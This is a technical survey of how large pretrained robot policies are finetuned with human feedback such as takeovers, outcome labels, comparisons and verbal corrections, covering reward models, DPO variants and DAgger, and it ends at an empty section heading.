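# Improving large pretrained robot models with human feedback

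## Pretrained robot policies and why they still need human feedback

A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot observes (camera images, the position of its arms, usually a written instruction) into what it does next. For decades, roboticists programmed or trained a separate policy for each task. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) place the shift to general-purpose policies in 2022 and 2023. Before then, researchers mostly used large language and vision models to recognise objects or draw up plans, and used separate controllers to move the robot. Since then, they have increasingly trained single networks that output the movements directly.

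Developers pretrain such a network on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, and then adapt it to a particular job. People give feedback during this second stage. A person watching the robot may take over the controls, say which of two attempts was better, mark an attempt as a success or a failure, or tell the robot aloud what to do differently. Engineers use these signals either to steer the policy while it runs or to change its weights. In *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) define a robotic foundation model by its varied pretraining, broad range of abilities and reusability for later adaptation, with no minimum size. Under this definition, developers should expect from the start that they will need to adapt the model.

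Pretrained policies come in two overlapping families. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, that has been extended to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, and it usually generates movements by diffusion or flow matching. Many VLAs also generate movements this way, and some researchers use "large behaviour model" for both families.

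Most of the training data are teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. Collecting them is slow, and the datasets are small compared with those used for language models. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) used about 1,700 hours of data for the models in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The Chinese company Meituan used 15,060 hours from 12 types of robot, along with 147 million samples of images and text, according to the summary in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026). Physical Intelligence reports "tens of thousands of hours" for the VLA described in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

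### From noise to movement

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one command at a time. The Toyota policy predicts 16 steps at once. Each step has 20 numbers for the position, orientation and opening of two grippers, so a chunk has 320 numbers. The robot carries out the first eight steps at ten per second and discards the rest, so the policy computes another chunk from new images every 0.8 seconds.

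The simplest way to train such a policy is to have the network output its single best guess at the demonstrated chunk, but this goes wrong when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average squared error would output the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the cup. Flow and diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random noise, so one draw can produce the left-hand path and another the right-hand one.

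A flow policy begins with a chunk of pure noise, $A^0$. A network $v_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes in the observation and instruction $o$, the current noisy chunk, and a number $s$ that runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (finished). Its output is a direction for every number in the chunk. The policy moves the chunk a little way in that direction and repeats. With $K$ steps in total, one step is

$$A^{s+1/K} = A^{s} + \frac{1}{K}\, v_\theta(o, A^{s}, s).$$

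With $K=10$, each step covers a tenth of the path from noise to action chunk, and after ten passes through the network the robot receives the finished chunk, $A^1$. To train the network, developers mix a demonstrated chunk $A$ with a sample of noise $\varepsilon$ as $(1-s)\varepsilon + sA$, and train it to output $A-\varepsilon$, the straight-line direction from the noise to the demonstration. Early in the process, many demonstrations fit the same noisy mixture, so the network outputs an average of their directions. The direction becomes more precise as the noise decreases and fewer demonstrations fit.

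A diffusion policy does nearly the same thing with different bookkeeping. Its network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise that is still in the chunk, and each step subtracts some of it. The TRI LBM Team writes the step from noise level $k$ to $k-1$ as

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, A^{k}, k)\right),$$

where a fixed schedule sets $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each level.

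### What pretraining buys

Few studies have tested robot pretraining with enough trials to be sure that it works, though many robot videos suggest it does. The Toyota study is the most careful available. Its 1,700 hours of pretraining data combine 545 hours of the institute's own data, covering 532 tasks, with about 1,150 hours from public collections. The team compared three kinds of policy: one trained from scratch on a single task, the pretrained model without further training, and the pretrained model finetuned on demonstrations of the task. All three share the same architecture, so differences should come from the data.

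The team ran 1,800 rollouts (attempts at a task) on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running. A computer shuffled the order, and an image overlay helped them lay out the objects the same way for each policy. For each policy and condition, the team ran 50 rollouts per real task and mostly 200 per simulated task.

Finetuned models outperformed single-task policies in results pooled across tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. The advantage was less consistent on individual tasks. Across 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining set, the finetuned model was statistically better on three under familiar conditions and on ten after the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. On five new and difficult real tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting a bicycle brake rotor, it had a higher success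 rate on two and got further through the steps on four. The single-task policy never finished setting a breakfast table.

Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed, by an overall factor of three to five according to the team. On the breakfast table task, a model finetuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them.

Without finetuning, the pretrained model was not statistically better than the single-task policy in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and it was worse in three. This may be partly specific to the model, which had a small language component and often responded poorly to instructions. The team saw promising early signs from larger VLAs. After the tests, the team also found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly, though a smaller rerun in simulation suggested that the effect was modest.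 Still, in this study pretraining reliably helped only after further training on the task in question.

Commercial practice in late 2026 follows the same pattern. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets other companies upload data, finetune the firm's models and run them over the internet. Early uses range from a wheel loader filling dump trucks in Utah to a robot that deburrs spacers for its own assembly, the latter after four days of iteration. Some of these uses are commercial deployments, but the company describes the same routine across its partners: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what data to collect next. Meituan's model also goes through a final stage of training under real-world conditions. NEO-VLA, a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime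 and Ropedia, needed 50 demonstrations for each of its three real-world tasks, as 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reported in November. None of these accounts describes a model that someone can assign to an unfamiliar job and leave unattended.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Pretraining mostly teaches a policy to copy recorded actions, which leads to a problem roboticists call compounding errors. The demonstrations cover only the situations that competent people got into. When the policy makes a small mistake, such as grasping one centimetre too high, the robot ends up in a situation slightly unlike any in the data. Its next action is then a little less reliable and takes it further from the situations in the data. The recordings show little about how to recover, because the demonstrators seldom had to.

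Some arithmetic shows how unforgiving this is. Take a task with 60 decisions and a policy that is right 99% of the time at each. If one mistake ruins the attempt and mistakes are independent, the robot finishes

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

of its tasks, or 55%. At the Toyota policy's pace of one chunk every 0.8 seconds, 60 decisions is only 48 seconds of work. Finishing 95% of attempts would take a policy that errs less than once in a thousand decisions.

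Neither assumption holds exactly. One mistake makes the next more likely, but many mistakes are not fatal. A robot that misses a mug can try again if its policy has learned to. With the same 1% error rate, a robot that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of about 15 of the 60 decisions off course, compared with 0.6 for a robot that always recovers after a single bad decision. Data about recovery can therefore be more useful than another batch of clean demonstrations, and the obvious source is the policy's own mistakes.

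Another limitation is that a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, as Amin and colleagues point out. Demonstrations given by remote control are often slow and clumsy, and a policy that copies them faithfully will be too.

It also copies unintended features of the recordings. Some of Toyota's demonstrations began with a pause because the control software was slow to load or the operator was slow to start. In simulation, policies trained on those recordings had trouble starting to move. When the TRI LBM Team cut the pauses out, the single-task policies improved, but the pretrained model more often started a task that nobody had asked for. The team calls this surprising and does not explain it, but cleaning the demonstrations is evidently not a complete fix either.

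### Reward, value and advantage

A training method needs some measure of how well the robot performed to do better than copying. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, provides three quantities that appear throughout work on human feedback.

A reward is a number that scores a single moment of a rollout. For robots that should finish a task quickly, a common choice is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the task ends here in success} \\ -C & \text{if it ends here in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

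where $C$ is a large penalty. The only thing that a person has to supply is the verdict at the end. The sum of the rewards over the whole rollout is its return, and a higher return means a quicker success.

A value function predicts how well the rest of the rollout will go from a given moment on. For a policy $\pi$ and an observation $o_t$ at time $t$, it is the average of the rewards still to come until the end, at time $T$:

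$$V^{\pi}(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\right].$$

If success is certain, a value of −20 under the reward above means the robot is about 20 steps from finishing. In practice, the value function is another neural network that engineers train on past rollouts.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function expected. Amin and colleagues calculate it by looking $N$ steps ahead:

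$$A^{\pi}(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V^{\pi}(o_{t+N})\right] - V^{\pi}(o_t).$$

The letter $A$ with a policy as its superscript denotes the advantage, not an action chunk. Suppose that the value is −20 and the robot spends five steps on a grasp, for a total reward of −5. If the grasp goes as expected, the value afterwards is −15 and the advantage is −5 − 15 + 20 = 0. If the robot drops the object and the value falls to −30, the advantage is −15. If the grasp goes unusually well and the value rises to −10, the advantage is +5.

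The advantage is useful because a "failed" label applies to a whole rollout, most of which may have been good. It helps locate the moment when the rollout went wrong, but if the value function's estimate for that situation is inaccurate, the advantage will point to the wrong action.

### Learning with a person present

Roboticists were correcting robots in person long before large models arrived. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), Baraka, Idrees and colleagues name this work and define it by three conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person, the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction, and the person's behaviour influences the robot's, which in turn influences what the person supplies next. The last condition excludes the usual way of gathering pretraining data, in which people record demonstrations before training begins.

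The 19 authors argue that pre-collected data has overshadowed learning through interaction, and that the search for a universal robot that works out of the box may push it aside. They say interaction lets a robot learn from fewer examples, fit the preferences of the people around it, and explore more safely. They also give three reasons why data and computing power will not be enough. First, language models train on trillions of examples, and a robot recording 30 frames a second would need over 1,000 years to approach that. Second, data from ordinary people are full of errors and contradictions, which someone has to clean up behind the scenes. Third, a robot cannot count on a connection to a data centre, so it should be able to learn on its own processor.

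The point about scale is sound for now, since Meituan's 15,060 hours amount to less than two years of continuous recording. A thousand robots could collect a thousand years' worth in one year, however, and the authors accept that robots may eventually have a dataset that large. They claim only that the first systems will have to work without one. The argument about computing looks weaker than when they made it, because most of the applications that Physical Intelligence shows ran on models hosted in the cloud. The company admits, though, that some had trouble with their network connections.

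The opposition between pretraining and interaction also seems overstated. Toyota's results suggest that pretraining makes each later demonstration more useful, and there is no obvious reason why corrections should be different. Physical Intelligence's partners choose which data to collect next based on the robot's failures, so the robot influences its teachers. This is a kind of interaction, though it takes days rather than the seconds Baraka and colleagues have in mind. Their stronger point is that far more effort has gone into enlarging datasets than into studying what a person beside the robot can usefully contribute, and how fast.

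### How a large pretrained policy differs from a small one

Much of the earlier interactive work used small policies that could change during a session. In TAMER, a framework that Baraka and colleagues cite, a person scores the robot's behaviour as it happens and the learner adjusts immediately. Engineers cannot simply replace this learner with a VLA, for several reasons.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Toyota's pretraining processed about 123 million training samples (48,000 batches of 2,560), and finetuning for one real task took another 9.6 million. That network is modest by current standards. Even NEO-VLA, which is considered compact, has a backbone with two billion weights. Running a full finetuning job after every correction is impractical, so engineers have to save up corrections, update only a small part of the system, or leave the weights unchanged.

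The second difficulty is that many reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the policy gave to an action, which is hard to calculate for a flow policy. These methods use it to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A small policy often outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which a simple formula gives the probability. A flow policy outputs only a finished chunk. To find the probability of that chunk, one has to trace it back through the steps to the noise it came from and calculate how much the network stretched or squeezed the space around it on the way. This is slow and awkward for a chunk of 320 numbers. Amin and colleagues cite the lack of a tractable probability as a reason why the standard methods are hard to apply to flow models, and their own method doesn't need one.

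Finetuning a large model on a narrow set of data can also erase abilities that nobody was testing, whereas a small policy for one task has little else to lose. When the NEO-VLA team finetuned its model on robot actions alone, the model lost the ability to understand and produce text, and it succeeded in only 10.7% of attempts on a simulated test of transfer to randomised scenes. When the team mixed in data that exercise visual and language understanding, the model kept nearly all of that ability and succeeded in 69.4% of attempts on the same test, as 凤凰网 reports. Narrow finetuning can therefore also worsen manipulation where the surroundings differ from those in the finetuning data. Human corrections tend to be narrow because people make them where the robot fails.

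Even so, a pretrained policy can already do a great deal. NEO-VLA still reached 90.9% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, with its backbone frozen and only the action-generating part trained, compared with 95.3% with full finetuning. Feedback can therefore build on attempts that already succeed. An untrained policy nearly always fails, so telling it that it failed carries almost no information, and there is no success to reinforce. A pretrained policy that folds a shirt correctly six times in ten produces both successes and failures on its own, so even a one-word verdict on each attempt helps to separate what worked from what did not.

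## Choosing which human signal to collect

A person can improve a pretrained policy by showing it what to do or evaluating its behavior. Demonstrations and takeovers contain robot actions, which a policy can copy directly. Outcome labels, comparisons and verbal corrections contain no actions, so the training method has to infer which actions would have been better.

| Signal | What it tells the learner | Skill it demands | Time it costs | Typical fault |
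|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task | Good remote control of the robot | The whole task plus a reset, often hundreds of times | Shows little about recovering from the policy's own mistakes |
| Takeover | What to do in a situation the policy got itself into | Remote control, and a sense of when to step in | Constant watching, but only short spells of driving | Misses errors that the operator notices late or not at all |
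| Outcome label | Whether the attempt succeeded | Knowing what a finished job looks like | Seconds, for someone already watching | Gives neither the place nor the cause of a failure |
| Comparison of two rollouts | Which one was better, overall or in one respect | Judging quality, with no robot control | Watching two rollouts | "Better" can mean several things at once |
| Spoken or written correction | What to do differently | Describing a movement clearly | One sentence per mistake | The policy may not act on the words |

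Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a generalist policy usually takes hundreds of good teleoperated demonstrations per task. Few people outside a laboratory can provide them. Takeovers also need a trained operator, but only for the parts of a rollout that go wrong. Almost anyone can pick the better of two videos, but each choice carries little information, so the robot may need many more rounds of feedback.

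### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a person watches rollouts A and B and prefers A. The usual way to learn from this answer is to assume that each rollout has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that people mostly choose the higher one but sometimes slip. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

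If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. With equal rewards it is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95.

Developers know the choices and want the rewards, so they use the formula in reverse. They train a neural network to score each video, adjusting its weights to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the recorded answers. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so the less likely answer changes the network more. The trained network, called a reward model, can score rollouts that nobody has compared.

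The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can rank a set of rollouts but can't show whether even the best one was good. The formula also assumes that people's errors are random and become rarer as that difference grows, which isn't true of someone who consistently overlooks the same flaw.

Each answer provides little information, so it helps to choose the pairs carefully. Bıyık and collaborators select the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the unknown reward, and report a tenfold gain in data efficiency over the selection methods of the time. They also found that an "about the same" option made the questions easier for people and the data more useful.

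### A reward model for many robots

Collecting new comparisons for every task would be expensive. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoided this by building pairs from existing recordings in which the better video is already known. Their dataset has just over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulations. They made the pairs in three ways:

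- They matched a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- They matched videos of two different tasks and supplied the instruction for only one of them.
- They took a successful video and played part of it backwards, so that a robot reaching for a cup appears to undo its progress.

Nobody compared videos for this project, but people had supplied the demonstrations, and often the instructions and verdicts, that made the pairs possible.

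Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion weights. Given an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos, it predicts which video shows the task done better. For the first video, it also predicts how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it is complete. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the training target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. This gives the rewards a fixed scale, which comparisons alone cannot provide. A robot that later learns from Robometer uses the progress estimate as its reward. It does not use the preference prediction directly, but training on comparisons still helps because both predictions come from the same network.

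Liang and colleagues measured how much each ingredient helps by adding them one at a time. The models had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using new recordings from three universities. The score, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. Without ties, 0.64 would mean that the model put 82% of pairs in the right order. The best earlier model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. (The paper gives Robometer's score as both 0.64 and 0.66, and the number of test recordings as both 571 and 976.) A more common test, which checks only that the predicted reward rises during a successful attempt, gave the three versions similar scores of 0.93 to 0.95. A reward model can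 therefore score well on successful attempts and still be poor at recognising failure.

Robometer then supplied the rewards for training a real robot arm running π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Within 45 minutes of practice, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when the rewards came from RoboReward. On a two-stage task it rose from 20% to 70%, while the policy trained with RoboReward finished at 20%. A person only had to put the objects back between attempts. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the first task (17 successes against 11) could partly be luck, though the larger gap on the second (14 against 4) is harder to attribute to luck.

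Robometer has no touch data, so it can miss a loose grip until the object slips. It also receives only a sample of the frames and may misjudge kinds of failure that are rare in its data.

A general-purpose vision-language model can also replace the annotator. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to compare 10,000 pairs of clips from simulated tasks, with three frames per clip. This took about ten hours. Small policies trained on Gemini's answers succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% for policies trained on reference labels and 52% for policies that copied all the data. The gap between the first two came almost entirely from two of the four tasks, opening a safe door and sweeping a puck into a hole. Where a model can judge results this well, people's time is better spent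 judging qualities that it cannot see or would not take into account.

### Finetuning a VLA on comparisons

Some methods skip the reward model and apply the comparisons to the policy itself. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), comes from work on language models. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extended this to whole rollouts of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights. For a preferred rollout $\tau_w$ and a rejected rollout $\tau_l$, the loss is

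$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratios count. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward replaced by how much more probable the policy has made the rollout. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions.

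Software generated the preferences. One model divided each task into stages and marked key points in the images, and a language model wrote a cost function for each stage, such as a penalty for collisions. The team ranked rollouts by combining these cost functions with the outcome and the probability the policy assigned to each rollout. Over 30 real-robot tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied step by step and 32.3% for SFT. Tuning the cost functions for safety cut the collision rate from 53% to 30%, while tuning them for speed reduced the number of steps but led to collisions in 58% of attempts.

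OpenVLA picks each action from a finite list and assigns a probability to every option, so the loss is easy to calculate. A flow policy provides no such number, so researchers usually substitute its training error on the action chunk $A$,

$$\ell_\theta(o, A) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\varepsilon}\left\| v_\theta\big(o,\,(1-s)\varepsilon + sA,\,s\big) - (A - \varepsilon)\right\|^2,$$

on the reasoning that a policy with a small error on a chunk is likely to produce it. The implied reward is then $\frac{\beta}{2}(\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$, which is positive if finetuning has reduced the error. As *DEFLECT* (2026) notes, the error is only a stand-in for the log-likelihood and does not equal it.

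A worse problem is that the DPO loss, like the Bradley-Terry model, depends only on the difference between the two chunks' rewards. Suppose the frozen policy has an error of 1 on both the preferred and the rejected chunk. If training raises these errors to 3 and 9, the implied rewards are $-\beta$ and $-4\beta$. The preferred chunk now leads by $3\beta$, so the loss has fallen, even though the policy has become worse at producing that chunk. Language models can have the same problem, but in a robot it may cause movements that resemble neither example.

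Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *FlowPRO* on a cosmetics-packing task. After one round of plain DPO, their flow-based VLA succeeded in 13% of attempts with objects in familiar starting positions and 5% with objects in unfamiliar ones. Copying the good actions gave 90% and 75%, and adding DPO to copying lowered these to 87% and 70%. The comparisons improved on copying alone only when the team also added a term that keeps the implied rewards close to zero, which raised success to 94% and 91%. Because the pairs came from operators' takeovers, the experiment tests the loss and provides little evidence about video comparisons as a signal. In the team's tests on four tasks, GRAPE's whole-rollout loss scored three to seven percentage points below their own method. They argue that summing over a whole rollout dilutes what the policy learns about any single moment.

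### Asking about one quality at a time

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the comparisons but changed both the question and the training method. Asking which rollout is better overall can force an arbitrary choice. For example, a robot serving toast may handle it with its gripper fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. The team therefore asked separate questions about qualities such as speed, smoothness and hygiene, which they call axes.

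They trained one reward model on all the answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss with the name of the axis as an extra input. They then used it to score every recorded rollout on every axis and added the scores to the rollout's instruction. If the robot handled the toast with its fingers, for example, the instruction might include "hygiene: -2.1". They finetuned π0.5, a flow-based VLA from Physical Intelligence, to copy all the rollouts, good and bad, given these annotated instructions. The policy learns what high- and low-scoring behaviour looks like, and at run time the user asks for high scores. This method needs only the ordinary flow training loss, so it avoids having to estimate the probability of an action.

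The team ran 20 rollouts per method on each of four real tasks. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Training method | Set table | Serve toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Copy demonstrations and successful rollouts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
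| Overall comparisons, several times more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Comparisons on several axes | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

Overall comparisons were no better on average than outcome labels used as a simple filter, even with several times as many pairs. Comparisons on several axes roughly doubled the success rate. The cube task favours these comparisons because it tests whether a user can direct the policy to a particular bowl. Without that task, the average success rates are still 73% for comparisons on several axes and 40% for the filter.

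Annotators compared 239 to 325 pairs per task, a moderate effort. For the toast task, they gave 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, about five each, and used 41 different labels. Each answer was about 1.85 times faster than an overall comparison because annotators answered several questions per viewing. At five answers per pair, an annotator still spends roughly 2.7 times as long on each pair. Calling the method "freeform" slightly overstates the evidence, since the team fixed the axes in advance for the other three real tasks. Users must also choose the target scores by hand.

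The training method mattered at least as much as the questions. In a simulated task with two objects to put away, Torne and colleagues compared two ways of using the same kind of multi-axis reward. A policy that received the scores as input succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 18% for a policy trained to copy rollouts with more weight on the high-scoring ones.

### What one bit per rollout can teach

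An outcome label is a yes or a no, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A success-or-failure label provides 0.97 bits of information when the policy succeeds 60% of the time, but only 0.29 bits when it succeeds 95% of the time and 0.24 bits when it succeeds 4% of the time. Identifying one bad decision among 60 takes $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits, so the learner needs many labelled rollouts, and typically a value function, to locate the mistake.

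With enough rollouts, outcome labels can teach a policy which of its attempts to copy and which situations tend to lead to failure. If the computer also records how long each attempt takes, the labels can favour quick successes. They cannot teach a movement that the policy never tries, and they do not distinguish careful successes from sloppy ones. In the table-setting task, policies trained on outcomes learned where the plates go but often dropped them into place. A stricter definition of success would have left too few positive examples, and a looser one would have rewarded dropping the plates.

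In two simulated tasks from Torne and colleagues, overall comparisons had a large advantage over outcome labels only when the policy rarely succeeded. In the task with two objects, copying the demonstrations succeeded 4% of the time. Methods based on outcome labels, which give one bit per rollout, reached 9% and 17%, while overall comparisons reached 73% to 79% because people can rank two failures by how far each one got. In the other task, placing a nut on a peg, copying already succeeded 73% of the time. A policy trained on outcomes reached 89%, and overall comparisons reached 89% to 95% with no gain in speed.

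Recording whether each attempt succeeded is still useful alongside finer judgements. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues obtained an average success rate of 34.6% by pairing random successes with random failures and 43.1% by using their full ranking. When they removed success or failure from the ranking, the rate fell to 34.4%.

### Corrections in words

People already correct one another by talking, and a single sentence can describe both the mistake and the fix. Engineers can use such sentences to train a reward model. Bıyık describes a method that learns from remarks about a single rollout, such as a request to cut a dessert into larger slices, and takes just over half as long as pairwise comparisons. A more tempting use is to add the sentence to the robot's instruction and expect the robot to behave differently at once.

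In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second use. They ran five public VLAs on four simulated pick-and-place tasks and collected 684 failed episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched each failure, with a timeline of the robot's movements, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. The team then reran each episode from the same starting point in several ways. A retry changed only the random seed. A correction added the new advice and kept the old seed. An inverted correction added the opposite advice. If a policy uses the advice, corrections should produce the most successes and inverted corrections the fewest.

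The authors checked the corrections in two stages. They first tried nine combinations of prompt and timeline format on 12 failures, inspected the 108 outputs, and kept the combination that gave the most accurate advice. They then reviewed 50 other episodes without knowing which model had produced them. The correction identified the cause of the failure in 44, and the robot could have carried out all 50. Six bad diagnoses in 50 are too few to account for the results, given here as the percentage of failed episodes that each kind of rerun rescued:

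| Models | Failed episodes | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions | 684 | 20.9 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| Retrained on the original instructions | 1,046 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Retrained on richer instructions | 963 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.8 |

For the public models, good corrections rescued half as many episodes as a retry with no correction. The neutral sentence, a request to follow the instruction and succeed, did almost as well as a retry, so extra text alone was not the problem. The seed was not the problem either. When the team used the retry's new seed with the corrections, the good ones rescued 10.8% of episodes and the inverted ones rescued 10.5%.

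Advice during the task did not help either. A second model monitored each attempt and issued a new instruction every eight steps. Average success fell from 69% to 57% for three general VLAs and from 63% to 46% for two designed to follow instructions better. When the second model issued instructions only after detecting a failure, the averages barely changed.

Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. A standard robot dataset has one instruction per episode, so a policy can treat language as a label for the task and take everything else from the images. They used a language model to write 272,662 sentences describing what the robot does in each segment, and retrained the five VLAs with them. To measure whether the robots followed corrections, they compared each robot's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. The paths differed in the requested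 direction in about 53% of cases before retraining, close to the 50% expected by chance, and in 84% afterwards.

Success improved much less. The retrained models rescued about as many episodes with corrections (12.1%) as with retries (14.4%). They also failed on three new tasks in which the instruction contained something the images did not show. No model took the specified route around an invisible barrier. When told which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to use, the retrained models complied in fewer than half of their successful attempts. The added sentences mostly described directions of movement, and the ability to follow them does not seem to have extended to other kinds of instruction.

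A machine wrote these corrections, and the tests cover only short tasks with one simulated arm, so a person talking to a robot during a long job might get better results. Some systems train the policy on a fixed set of spoken or written commands, and Park and colleagues accept that such policies follow those commands. The results are evidence against relying on free-form advice to a policy that was never trained on such advice.

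### A rule for choosing

The base policy's rollouts are the best guide to which signal to collect, so engineers should watch some before collecting anything else. If the policy never makes a movement the task requires, a person has to supply it through a takeover or a demonstration, because no amount of judging will produce it. If the policy already succeeds fairly often and success is unmistakable, outcome labels are the easiest choice. Operators should record outcome labels in any case, since each takes only seconds.

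Comparisons are worth the extra effort when the robot gets each part of the task right in some rollouts but seldom all parts in the same rollout, or when some successes are much better than others. Annotators should then compare rollouts on named qualities, and the training method should suit the policy. For a flow policy, that currently means including scores in the instruction or using a preference loss with safeguards, not plain DPO.

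Before collecting verbal corrections, an operator should test whether the robot responds to them. The operator can give a correction and then its opposite from the same starting position, and repeat the pair several times. If the robot moves the same way under both, the operator should take the controls to correct it instead.

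## Taking over from the robot and training on the corrections

Engineers collect and use the corrections from takeovers in a loop:

1. Run the current policy on the task.
2. Decide when a person should take the controls.
3. Record the person's actions while they fix the problem.
4. Hand control back to the policy, or end the rollout.
5. Add the corrections to the earlier training data.
6. Retrain the policy and start again with the new version.

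Methods differ mainly in who decides when a person takes over and what that person does next. Merging the data and retraining are also harder with large models.

### DAgger and what its guarantee assumes

The loop comes from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. With each round, the dataset covers more of the situations the policy actually gets into.

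Ross and colleagues also proved how much this can help. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If a policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits, the best general guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With enough rounds and data, at least one of the policies from DAgger satisfies a different bound, up to a constant:

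$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N.$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

For a task with 60 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound on extra cost is 36 for plain copying. For DAgger, it is 0.6 if $u=1$ and 3 if $u=5$. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, $u$ can be as large as 60, which raises DAgger's bound to 36 as well. DAgger's guarantee is therefore useful only when the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes.

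The proof has other conditions that robots rarely meet. The expert has to answer in every situation the policy visits. The training loss has to be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss isn't. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, whereas the robot studies below ran between two and ten rounds. The theorem explains why the loop should help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular VLA.

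### Letting the person decide when to step in

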